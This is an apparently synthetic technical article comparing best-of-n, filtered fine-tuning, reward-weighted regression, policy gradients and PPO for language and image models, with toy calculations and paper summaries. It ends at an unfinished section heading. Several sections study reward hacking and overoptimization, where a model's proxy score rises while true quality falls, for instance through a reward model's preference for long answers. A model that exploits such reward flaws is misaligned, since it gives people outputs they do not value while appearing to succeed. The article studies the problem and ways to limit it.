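# Rejection sampling and gradient-based reward optimization compared in language and image models

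## Four ways to train or steer a model with a reward score

A generative model samples its outputs, so the same prompt can produce a different answer or picture each time. Reward optimization starts with a working model and a function that scores every output, and it makes high-scoring outputs more frequent. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant and to raise the share of math problems a model solves. For image models, the score usually measures how well a picture matches its prompt or how attractive people find it.

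One broad way to use a reward score is to sample many outputs and keep the good ones or give them more weight. The other is to work out how the expected reward changes with the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and move the parameters in the direction that increases it. The two approaches can differ in how many samples they need, how soon the model exploits flaws in the reward, and how much of its original behaviour they preserve.

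The *base model* is the model before reward optimization, even if developers have already fine-tuned it to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the model viewed as a probability distribution, where π(y|x) is the probability of output y given prompt x. The policy starts out identical to the base model, π₀, and changes during training. A *rollout* is one complete output sampled from the policy during training.

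Where a problem has a known answer, the reward can come from a *verifier*, a program that checks whether an output is correct. Nobody can write such a program for "helpful" or "beautiful", so developers train a second network, a reward model, to predict human judgments. They then optimize its score, which is called a *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is what the proxy stands for, either human judgment or a separate reward model that experimenters treat as the truth because it is cheaper than collecting human judgments. *Overoptimization* occurs when the proxy keeps rising while the true reward falls. It is called *reward hacking* when the model exploits a specific flaw, such as a reward model's tendency to score long answers higher.

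*KL divergence* measures how far the policy π has moved from the base model π₀. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own outputs, measured in nats, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. At 2.3 nats, the policy's outputs are, on geometric average, ten times as probable under the policy as under the base model.

### Selecting outputs

The simplest method, *best-of-n*, steers the model without changing its parameters. It draws n outputs, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. In *filtered fine-tuning*, developers sample outputs, keep those with high rewards, and train the model to imitate them with the ordinary supervised loss.

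Many papers call filtered fine-tuning "rejection sampling", and some use the name for best-of-n too. Lambert's (2026) textbook on language model post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the name to an algorithm in computational statistics. To sample from a difficult distribution q, the algorithm draws y from an easier distribution π₀ and accepts it with probability q(y)/(Mπ₀(y)), where the constant M is large enough that this ratio never exceeds 1. The accepted draws follow q exactly. Keeping the best of n candidates does not sample from a fixed target distribution, because the resulting distribution changes with n. Filtering with a verifier does match the statistical meaning if it keeps every correct answer and discards every wrong one, because the remaining answers are exact samples from the base model's distribution over correct answers.

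In a toy example, the base model produces A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-2 returns A only if both draws are A, which happens with probability 0.6² = 0.36. It returns A or B if neither draw is C, which happens with probability 0.9² = 0.81. B therefore has probability 0.81 − 0.36 = 0.45, and C has the remaining 0.19.

Doubling the number of samples has nearly doubled the frequency of C. Getting C nine times in ten takes 22 draws, but would take about 2.3 million if C had a base probability of one in a million. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) say the main weakness of pure selection is that it works well mostly when the base model already produces high-reward outputs often.

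### The best trade-off between reward and closeness

Instead of choosing n and accepting whatever distribution results, one can state the desired trade-off and solve for the distribution. The usual objective is the *KL-regularized* one:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward, E is the average over the policy's outputs, and β is the price, in units of reward, of each nat of movement. The solution takes two lines. Let Z(x) be the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over the base model's outputs, and define

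q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Rewriting the objective in terms of q gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals q, so q is the optimum. It is obtained by multiplying each base probability by exp(r/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one.

With β = 1, the multipliers for A, B and C are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing by the sum gives final probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. A smaller β shifts the distribution towards C, and a very large β keeps it very close to the base model's. An output with zero base probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

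Several methods target this same q. *Reward-weighted regression* (RWR) trains a model on its own outputs with supervised learning, weighting each example by a positive function of its reward. If the weight is exp(r/β)/Z and the samples come from the base model, RWR fits the policy to q. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) derive this training rule in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*. They also prove that, for bounded rewards, the output distribution of "soft" best-of-n approaches q as n grows. Soft best-of-n picks one of the n candidates at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β).

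A training-free method, a supervised method and regularized reinforcement learning can all target the same distribution, q. Their results can still differ because samples are finite and a network cannot represent every distribution. RWR minimizes KL(q ‖ π), which penalizes the policy for missing outputs that q favours, while regularized reinforcement learning minimizes KL(π ‖ q), which penalizes it for producing outputs that are rare under q.

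### One update, different weights

*Policy gradient* methods directly maximize the expected reward, which is the sum over outputs of π(y|x) r(x, y). Since ∇π = π ∇log π, its gradient is the average over sampled outputs of r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x). The vector ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest, and the reward scales the step. This rule, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. The reward enters only as a number, so it can come from a verifier or any other black box.

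Filtered fine-tuning, RWR and policy gradients all take steps of one form:

step ∝ average over samples of w(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the policy-gradient method GRPO, sorted training methods this way, by the source of the samples and the coefficient on the gradient.

| Method | Usual source of samples | Weight w(x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | base model, or the policy at the start of a round | 1 if kept, 0 if discarded |
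| RWR | base model, or an earlier policy | exp(r/β)/Z |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | current policy | r |
| Policy gradient with a baseline | current policy | r − b |

The baseline b is typically an estimate of the average reward for the prompt; GRPO uses the mean reward of a group of outputs. Subtracting b from the reward gives below-average outputs a negative weight, so the update lowers their probability. On fresh samples, the subtraction usually makes the step less noisy without changing its average, because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own outputs. The weight can also include a KL penalty. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes this weight as r − β log(π/π₀).

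In the toy model, suppose the parameters are three logits, unrestricted numbers that a softmax function converts into probabilities. The gradient for each logit is the output's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The average is 0.5, so the first step is proportional to −0.30 for A, +0.15 for B and +0.15 for C. B and C get equal increases because C's reward exceeds the average by three times as much as B's, but the model samples C a third as often. Once the average reward passes 1, B's reward is below average and its logit starts to fall. Without regularization, following the exact gradient eventually puts all the probability on C. With a KL penalty at β = 1, it ends at the exponential weighting above.

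For the next table, suppose the reward model's score of 2 for C is a mistake, and people would score A and C at 0 and B at 1.

| Distribution | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward | KL from base (nats) | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Exponential weighting, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
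| Unregularized training, at its end | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 0 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, while the true reward rises and then falls to zero. This shows why comparing methods at a single stopping point can mislead. The order of the rows doesn't rank the methods, since a large n or a tiny β would also put nearly all the probability on C.

The methods differ in how readily they keep a model close to the base model. Uehara and colleagues observe that policy gradients and reward backpropagation still work without a KL penalty (β = 0), whereas exponential reward weighting is undefined there. They therefore recommend the weighted methods when the reward model is learned and fallible, and the unconstrained ones when the reward is accurate and developers want outputs beyond what the base model usually produces. This advice is sensible, but it concerns only what each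 method makes easy, since a developer can also add a KL penalty to a policy gradient or repeat filtering until little of the base model's behavior remains.

### Where filtering and policy gradients part ways

If the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, filtered fine-tuning and REINFORCE without a baseline give each sample the same weight, and wrong outputs contribute nothing to either update. The two methods therefore take the same step when they train on fresh samples from the current policy.

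Scoring correct answers +1 and wrong answers −1 makes the average step twice the filtering step. This is because subtracting a baseline of −1 changes the rewards to 2 and 0 without changing the average step. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) finds the same factor of two when it presents fine-tuning on correct outputs as a special case of policy gradient.

REINFORCE divides the sum of its gradients by the number of samples, N. A filtering method that averages over the K correct answers to each prompt divides by K instead, which gives more influence to prompts the model rarely answers correctly. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that dividing by N follows the gradient of the success rate p, and that in the limit of many samples, averaging over only the correct answers follows the gradient of log p, which is larger by a factor of 1/p.

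With finite N the factor is (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p. At 16 samples per prompt, the factor is about 15 for a prompt with a 1% success rate and 2 for one with a 50% success rate. The paper reports gains of up to 20 times over GRPO in test-time scaling efficiency from little more than this change of divisor. Keeping exactly one correct answer per prompt makes the same change, while pooling all the correct answers across prompts keeps REINFORCE's relative weighting of prompts.

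Beyond the divisor, three things separate the methods in practice.

Filtered fine-tuning often trains for a long time on samples from the base model, which become stale as the policy changes. Training then keeps moving the policy towards a filtered version of the base model's distribution. In the toy model, keeping B and C from base samples leads to probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and further training on the same data never changes that ratio. *DeepSeekMath* compared one-time filtering with a version that sampled from the current policy, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model on two mathematics benchmarks. The two did about equally well early in training, when the policy still resembled its starting point, but sampling from the current policy did clearly better later.

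A trainer can correct for staleness by multiplying each weight by the ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x), where μ is the policy that produced the sample. For text, this ratio is a product over all the tokens (the words or word fragments a language model writes), so it can become very large or close to zero, which makes the updates noisy.

**Negative weights** lower the log-probability of bad outputs, which has no lower bound, whereas raising the log-probability of good outputs is limited because no probability exceeds 1. With fresh samples, the decrease limits itself because the model rarely generates an output that has become improbable. With stale samples, the same wrong answer keeps appearing, and training keeps lowering its log-probability.

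In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues trained Meta's language model Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics problems, with 16 solutions per question, a reward of +1 or −1, and no KL penalty. REINFORCE on the stale samples improved accuracy at first, but accuracy then collapsed, until most of the model's outputs no longer contained a final answer in the required form.

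Training on only the correct solutions was stable but reached substantially lower accuracy than the method Le Roux and colleagues propose. Their method keeps the wrong solutions but multiplies their weight by π/μ, capped at 1, so the push away from a wrong solution weakens as that solution becomes improbable. Wrong solutions evidently contain useful information, but applying their weights without a limit risks making training unstable.

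**Update limits.** PPO, the standard policy-gradient method for language models before GRPO, stops learning from a sample once the ratio π/μ has moved more than a small margin, often 20%, from 1 in the direction the reward favours. This clipping guards against large steps, but it also stalls learning on stale data. In the same experiment, PPO soon made little progress because most samples had fallen outside the margin. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) adds both the ratio and the clipping to filtered fine-tuning, so these limits are not unique to policy gradients.

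### How text and image models generate

Every weight in the common form multiplies ∇log π(y|x), so a method that uses it needs the log-probability of an output. For most language models this is easy. The model writes one token at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

and its logarithm is a sum of numbers that the network has already computed. The likelihood is exact, and the supervised loss is simply its negative.

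Diffusion models, such as the early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, work differently. Generation begins with an image of pure Gaussian noise, x_T, and removes the noise over T steps. At each step the network reads the current noisy image and the prompt and predicts the mean of a slightly cleaner image, and the standard sampler adds a little fresh noise. The last image, x₀, is the output. Many different sequences of intermediate images could have led to the same x₀, so its probability is an integral over all of them:

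p(x₀) = ∫ p(x_T) p(x_{T−1}|x_T) ⋯ p(x₀|x₁) dx₁ ⋯ dx_T

This integral has no usable closed form. An exact method exists, but *Generative Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which treats diffusion models that choose actions, notes that it requires solving a differential equation and accumulating derivatives along the entire denoising path. Doing this for every training sample is far too slow.

Best-of-n works unchanged for image models because it doesn't require a likelihood. Filtered fine-tuning and RWR require an approximation, in which the trainer applies the weights to the ordinary denoising loss instead of the log-likelihood. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies this as a weakness of RWR, because the denoising loss uses only the final images and not the steps that produced them.

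Policy gradients can avoid the approximation by treating each denoising step as a decision. Each step is a draw from a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and variance, so its probability is easy to compute, as *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) explains. If y stands for the whole denoising path instead of the final image, log π(y|x) is again a sum of computable terms, and the common form applies. The expected reward does not change, because the reward depends only on the final image.

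Flow models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 also turn Gaussian noise into images, but their usual sampler adds no noise during sampling, so there are no step probabilities to use. *GARDO* (2025) describes a sampler for the same model that provides them by adding noise at each step.

The difference therefore depends mainly on how a model generates its output, and only loosely on whether that output is text or images. Some newer models produce text or other tokens by denoising. *dVLA-RL* (2026) points out that these discrete diffusion models also lack a tractable token-by-token likelihood, because many denoising paths can lead to the same sequence, and that most reinforcement learning methods for them rely on approximations.

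*Reward backpropagation* falls outside the common form altogether. Once the random noise ε is fixed, a diffusion model's image is a smooth function of its parameters θ: y = f(x, ε; θ). If the reward model is a neural network, the trainer can differentiate the reward with respect to every pixel and pass the result back through the denoising steps to the parameters:

gradient = average over noise of (∂r/∂y) · (∂y/∂θ)

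Reward backpropagation uses the direction in which each pixel should change to raise the score, whereas a policy gradient uses only the score itself, such as a 7 when the average was 5. Uehara and colleagues describe training with reward backpropagation as much faster than with PPO because of this extra information. The method uses no log-probabilities and no single weight per sample. It has to store the intermediate steps in memory, and its gradients can become unstable over a long chain, so some implementations pass them through only the last few steps.

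The method needs a differentiable reward and an output that varies smoothly with the parameters. A verifier that returns correct or incorrect has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Sampled text does not vary smoothly, because a small change in the parameters either leaves a token unchanged or replaces it with a different one. Likewise, the toy model has no output between B and C, so the reward has no slope to follow from one to the other.

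## Best-of-n sampling with a flawed reward model

Best-of-n has one setting, the number of samples, so a short calculation explains most of its behaviour, including why a flawed reward model does more damage as n grows.

### What selection does to the distribution

For a given prompt, let F(r) be the probability that a random output of the base model scores below r, and suppose that no two draws tie. Best-of-n returns a particular output y if one draw is y and the other n − 1 all score lower. Any of the n draws can be the winner, so the density of the returned output is

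πₙ(y|x) = n F(r(x, y))^(n−1) π₀(y|x).

In best-of-n sampling, an output's reward r affects its probability only through its rank among the base model's outputs, expressed as a percentile u = F(r) from 0 to 1. With n = 16, an output at the very top (u = 1) becomes 16 times as probable as under the base model, while one at the median (u = 0.5) becomes about 2,000 times less probable.

The *win rate* is the probability that the returned output outscores one fresh sample from the base model. Among n + 1 independent draws, each is equally likely to be the best, and n of them belong to best-of-n, so the win rate is n/(n + 1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n u^(n−1)) over the returned outputs. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives

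KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | Win rate | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 |
| 8,192 | 99.99% | 8.01 |

These values are the same for every prompt, model and reward. Divergence from the base model grows slowly with n, and reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples per answer.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula is only an upper bound when outputs are discrete, as text is, though many papers have used it as if it were exact. For discrete outputs, best-of-n returns y with probability exactly F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the probability that a sample from the base model scores at most as high as y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

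In the toy model with outputs A, B and C, best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.12 nats from the base model, whereas the KL formula gives 0.19. The formula's value is too high because both draws are the same output 46% of the time, and selection then changes nothing. The win rate, with ties counted as half, is 62.6% instead of 66.7%. As n grows, the exact KL levels off at 2.30 nats, where C has all the probability, while the formula's value keeps rising.

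The formula's error rarely matters for long answers. If no single output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is about 0.005 nats for n = 16 and δ = 0.00001. But for prompts with one obvious answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose by n = 20 with Google's Gemma 9B model. Because the formula overstates the KL, published curves that plot reward against the formula's value make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is.

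### Close to optimal, if the reward is right

Best-of-n achieves almost the highest win rate possible at a given KL divergence from the base model. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, showed this by treating the percentile u as the reward. The win rate is the average of u, so maximizing the KL-regularized objective with u in place of r gives the highest win rate at a given KL. The solution multiplies the base probabilities by exp(cu) for some constant c, whereas best-of-n multiplies them by n u^(n−1).

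The two curves differ in shape but give nearly the same win rates. At the KL of best-of-2, the optimal policy wins 67.6% of comparisons and best-of-2 wins 66.7%. Gui and colleagues found that this gap is the largest for any n. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) concludes that, under simplifying assumptions, best-of-n and the optimal KL-constrained policy become equivalent for long outputs if n grows exponentially with output length.

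Gui and colleagues assume that the reward used to select the output is also the true reward, so their theorem does not cover a reward model's mistakes. Their result also depends on counting a narrow win the same as a large one. That suits rewards learned from pairwise preferences, where only the order of two answers is known, but it does not suit every reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs, with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. In this example, the average reward per nat of best-of-n stays visibly below the optimum until n reaches about 50.

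In the toy model, the reward model scores C highest, but people value only B. The mean true reward is therefore the probability of selecting B, which is 0.9ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ.

| n | Exact KL (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 1.21 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 1.38 | 1.72 | 0.28 |
| 32 | 2.12 | 1.97 | 0.03 |

With few samples, selection mostly replaces A with B, which is a real improvement. C is rare, so it takes more draws to appear, but best-of-n always selects it when it does. From n = 12 onwards, best-of-n is worse than no selection.

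### The rise and fall on GSM8K

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, observed this pattern on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. The proxy was OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project, and the true reward was whether the final answer was correct. They generated about 20,000 answers to each test question with each base model, then repeatedly drew subsets of up to 8,192 answers and selected the one the reward model scored highest in each subset.

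As n grew, accuracy first rose above that of a single sample and then fell, while the OASST score of the chosen answers kept rising. At n = 8,192, accuracy was below the base model's for all four models in the tables. The drop ranged from 3.1% of base accuracy for Microsoft's Phi-3-Small to 12.1% for Mistral-7B. Earlier experiments with a gold reward model had shown the same rise and fall.

A better reward model, the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM, removed the problem, and best-of-8,192 raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 63.7%. On one question that Huang and colleagues examined, ArmoRM scored a right answer above every wrong one, so with enough samples best-of-n would always answer that question correctly. At large n, the result depends on which answers score highest, which a reward model's average accuracy predicts poorly.

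*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) repeated the GSM8K test with three base models and an OpenAssistant reward model. The reward model's score again rose with n while accuracy peaked and then fell, so a developer needs some information about the true reward to choose the best n.

### Why more samples eventually hurt

Huang and colleagues describe the fall with two quantities: ε², the reward model's mean squared error over the base model's outputs, and the *coverage coefficient* C, which measures how hard good outputs are to find. For a comparison policy π\* that gives good answers, C is the average of π\*(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over that policy's outputs. If the base model answers a question correctly with probability p, and π\* is the base model's distribution over correct answers, C is 1/p.

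The *regret* is how far the expected true reward of best-of-n falls short of that of π\*. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, it is at most

C log(1/ε²)/n + √(nε²).

The term with n in the denominator is the risk that none of the draws is a good answer, and it shrinks as n grows. The other term is the harm from the reward model's errors, and it grows with n. The density above shows that selection makes no output more than n times as probable, so it can multiply the mean squared error by at most n. A reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.05 could therefore have one as high as 0.2 on the outputs of best-of-16. At n = 400 this upper limit reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, and guarantees nothing.

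This is a worst case, but rare mistakes can come close to it. Suppose the base model gives a certain wrong answer once in 10,000 samples, and the reward model ranks it above everything else. Best-of-16 returns that answer 0.16% of the time, and best-of-8,192 returns it 56% of the time. A test of the reward model on a few hundred ordinary outputs would probably miss the mistake.

The best n balances the two terms and is roughly proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3). It is larger for harder questions and smaller for worse reward models, but a developer seldom knows how hard a given prompt is or how inaccurate the reward model is on it. Even with the ideal n, regret can be as large as a multiple of ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues constructed problems where no choice of n does better. The lower limit on regret for any selection method is proportional to ε, which is smaller than ε^(2/3) when ε is below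 1. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, regret is about 0.046 for best-of-n, compared with a limit of 0.01.

Best-of-n reaches the better rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when the largest value of π\*/π₀ is not much above its average. This condition holds for questions with right and wrong answers, because the ratio is 1/p for every correct answer, where p is the probability that the base model π₀ answers correctly. So the theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is hard to beat on benchmarks like GSM8K.

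### Stopping the fall with InferenceTimePessimism

With best-of-n, the number of samples also determines how strongly the reward model's ranking counts. *InferenceTimePessimism*, the algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, separates the two. It aims for the distribution

π₀(y|x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β),

where β controls how cautiously the method treats high scores, and λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the optimum of a regularized objective that replaces KL with the χ² divergence, half the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over the base model's outputs. Squaring the ratio makes it expensive to multiply the probability of a rare output many times over, which is how a rare error does its damage.

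The algorithm draws N outputs, gives each a score r, and finds the λ for which the weights max(0, (r − λ)/β) average to one. It then goes through a set of samples, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. This is rejection sampling in the statistical sense, with a target distribution that does not change with N.

In the toy model with β = 0.5, λ is 0 and the weights for A, B and C are 0, 2 and 4. Dividing by the largest weight gives acceptance probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. Of the accepted outputs, 60% are B and 40% are C, so the mean true reward is 0.60. Increasing N does not change these figures. But β still has to suit the reward model, since at β = 0.1 the method always returns C and the true reward is zero.

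Once N is large enough, regret is guaranteed to stay below a multiple of √(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β, no matter how much further N grows. Setting β to about ε/√C lowers this bound to the best rate any method can achieve, but that value, like the ideal n, depends on C and ε, which are unknown. If regret starts out below the bound, performance can still decline as N grows, but regret cannot rise above the bound.

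The next table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the base model, with a budget of 8,192 samples. Standard errors are about 1 to 2 points.

| Base model | Best-of-n, OASST | Pessimism, OASST | Best-of-n, ArmoRM | Pessimism, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
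| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

With the weak reward model, pessimism turned every loss into a gain, although the gains for the two Phi models are too small to distinguish from zero. With the strong reward model, there was no loss to prevent, and Mistral-7B did about ten points worse with pessimism. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for each case but left n at 8,192. They report that best-of-n with a tuned n performs about as well, as their theory predicts for such tasks. Pessimism's practical advantage is that a developer who has found a good β can draw more samples without retuning it.

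### Softening the choice

Another remedy is soft best-of-n, the randomized choice that approaches the exponentially weighted distribution q as n grows. With β fixed, drawing more samples therefore doesn't keep pushing it towards the highest score. It behaves like best-of-n when β is very small and like the base model when β is very large.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, KL(q ‖ π) is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n, where π is the distribution that soft best-of-n produces. This guarantee is useful for gentle optimization, such as β = 1, where 16 samples bring the bound down to 0.017 nats. It is weak when optimization is aggressive, and at β = 0.1 it takes about 5,500 samples to bring the bound down to 1 nat.

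Staying close to q does not help if q itself favours the wrong outputs. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) bounds the regret of soft best-of-n under a flawed proxy, measured against a policy that always gives the truly best answer. The bound is the sum of a term for reward errors, a term for having too few samples, and a term for softness that grows with β. For ordinary best-of-n the softness term vanishes, but the error term depends on the reward model's single worst mistake. Softening replaces that worst mistake with an average that still gives large mistakes extra weight. If the reward is perfect, softening only raises the bound. If it is flawed, some values of β can make the bound smaller than it is for ordinary best-of-n.

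These are upper bounds on regret, so a smaller bound does not prove that a method does better. A lower bound would settle the matter. The upper bounds are also very loose for language models because the error term includes a factor of 1/√p, where p is the base probability of the top-scoring answer. If p is one in a million, the factor is 1,000.

Aminian and colleagues ran a more direct experiment. They sampled answers from OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, to prompts that probe safety weaknesses, and used another language model's judgments as the true reward. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and softening reduced the fall. In the toy model, however, softening at large n cannot raise the true reward above 0.38 with any value of β, whereas plain best-of-4 reaches 0.53.

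The choice of remedy may also depend on how one measures success. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judged methods by win rate instead of expected true reward, because win rate is closer to how developers train and test reward models. Best-of-n was still open to reward hacking, but they found a simple variant that provably eliminates reward hacking and is statistically optimal. They also proved that earlier approaches are suboptimal for win rate.

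*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) adjusts the base model's sampling temperature and combines several reward models, with weights calibrated to limit hacking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a single, unmodified reward model and makes the selection more pessimistic. It notes that ensembles of reward models reduce hacking but do not eliminate it.

### Paying for every answer

Because these methods don't change the model's weights, a developer who finds a flaw in the reward model can replace the reward model the same day, or return to the base model by setting n to 1. But best-of-n needs n generations and n reward scores for every answer, for as long as the system is in use. At n = 16, a million answers take 16 million generations.

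Sampling until an output passes a fixed score threshold takes fewer draws on average than best-of-n sampling for the same win rate. According to Beirami and colleagues' formulas, a threshold that 2 in 17 samples pass matches the 94.1% win rate of best-of-16 with an average of 8.5 draws. It moves the distribution further, by 2.14 nats instead of 1.84, because it treats all outputs above the threshold alike. The number of draws also varies from prompt to prompt, and a threshold set too high may keep the sampler running for a very long time.

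If a model will be used heavily, a developer can instead train it to imitate the best-of-n distribution, as Gui and colleagues did with n = 8. The extra sampling then happens during training, and each answer takes only one generation.

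## Best-of-n and PPO against a known true reward

Finding the point where optimization starts to do harm requires measuring the true reward at many stages, which would take many human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model instead of human judges to supply the true reward. This made it possible to trace the full rise and fall of the true reward under both best-of-n and the policy-gradient method PPO, using the same base model and the same reward models.

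### A large reward model in place of people

The gold reward model, whose score counted as the true reward, had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. The 1.2-billion-parameter base model generated 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair to the same prompt, and Gao and colleagues labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held out 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

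They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n or PPO and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. They shifted all scores so that the base model averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one.

### How PPO limits each step

A plain policy gradient uses each batch of rollouts for one update and then discards it. Taking several steps on the same batch would save samples, but it often changes the policy far too much. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO to allow the extra steps without such large changes.

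In a language model, PPO works token by token. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. Let A be the *advantage*, the reward measured against a baseline, which usually comes from a learned value function. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where "clip" confines ρ to the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. This is the clipping described earlier: with A = 1 the gradient vanishes once ρ passes 1.2, and with A = −1 once it falls below 0.8. The minimum matters when an update has moved a token the wrong way. If A = 1 and ρ has dropped to 0.7, the objective is 0.7 and still has a slope, so training can restore the lost probability.

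Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO on seven simulated robot-control tasks, using a scale where an untrained policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The version with a clipping parameter of 0.2 averaged 0.82. The version without clipping or any penalty averaged −0.39, which is worse than the untrained policy.

Clipping only limits how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself. Over many batches, the policy can still move far from the base model, so developers often add a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues used that penalty in only one set of their PPO runs.

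### Two fitted laws

With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the average gold score R closely followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. (This β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient in the KL-regularized objective.) In both laws, α determines the early gains and β determines how strongly overoptimization reduces them.

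Setting the derivative of the gold score to zero gives the peak for each method. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β) with a value of α²/(4β). For PPO, α − β log d − β = 0, so the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) with a value of βd. The best-of-n score falls back to the base model's at twice the peak d, which is four times the peak KL. The PPO score falls back to it at e times the peak d, or about 7.4 times the peak KL.

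The next table uses illustrative rather than fitted coefficients, with α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.45 and β = 0.15 for PPO.

| KL from base (nats) | n needed for this KL | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 150 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.69 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 0.97 |
| 55 | out of reach | – | 1.11 (peak) |
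| 403 | out of reach | – | 0 |

The best evidence for the best-of-n law is that it extrapolated well to new data. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The PPO law had a weaker test because they had already seen the high-KL data when they chose its form. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so they don't expect it to hold close to the base model. Neither formula fit the proxy scores satisfactorily, so developers can't use the laws to predict how large the gap between proxy and gold scores will be.

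The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For PPO, a single α worked for every size, and only β fell as reward models grew. Because β appears inside an exponential in the formula for the peak, a small decrease in β can shift the peak substantially. In the illustrative case, cutting β from 0.15 to 0.12 moves PPO's peak from 55 to 245 nats and raises its height from 1.11 to 1.88.

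A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

### Why the gold score turns down

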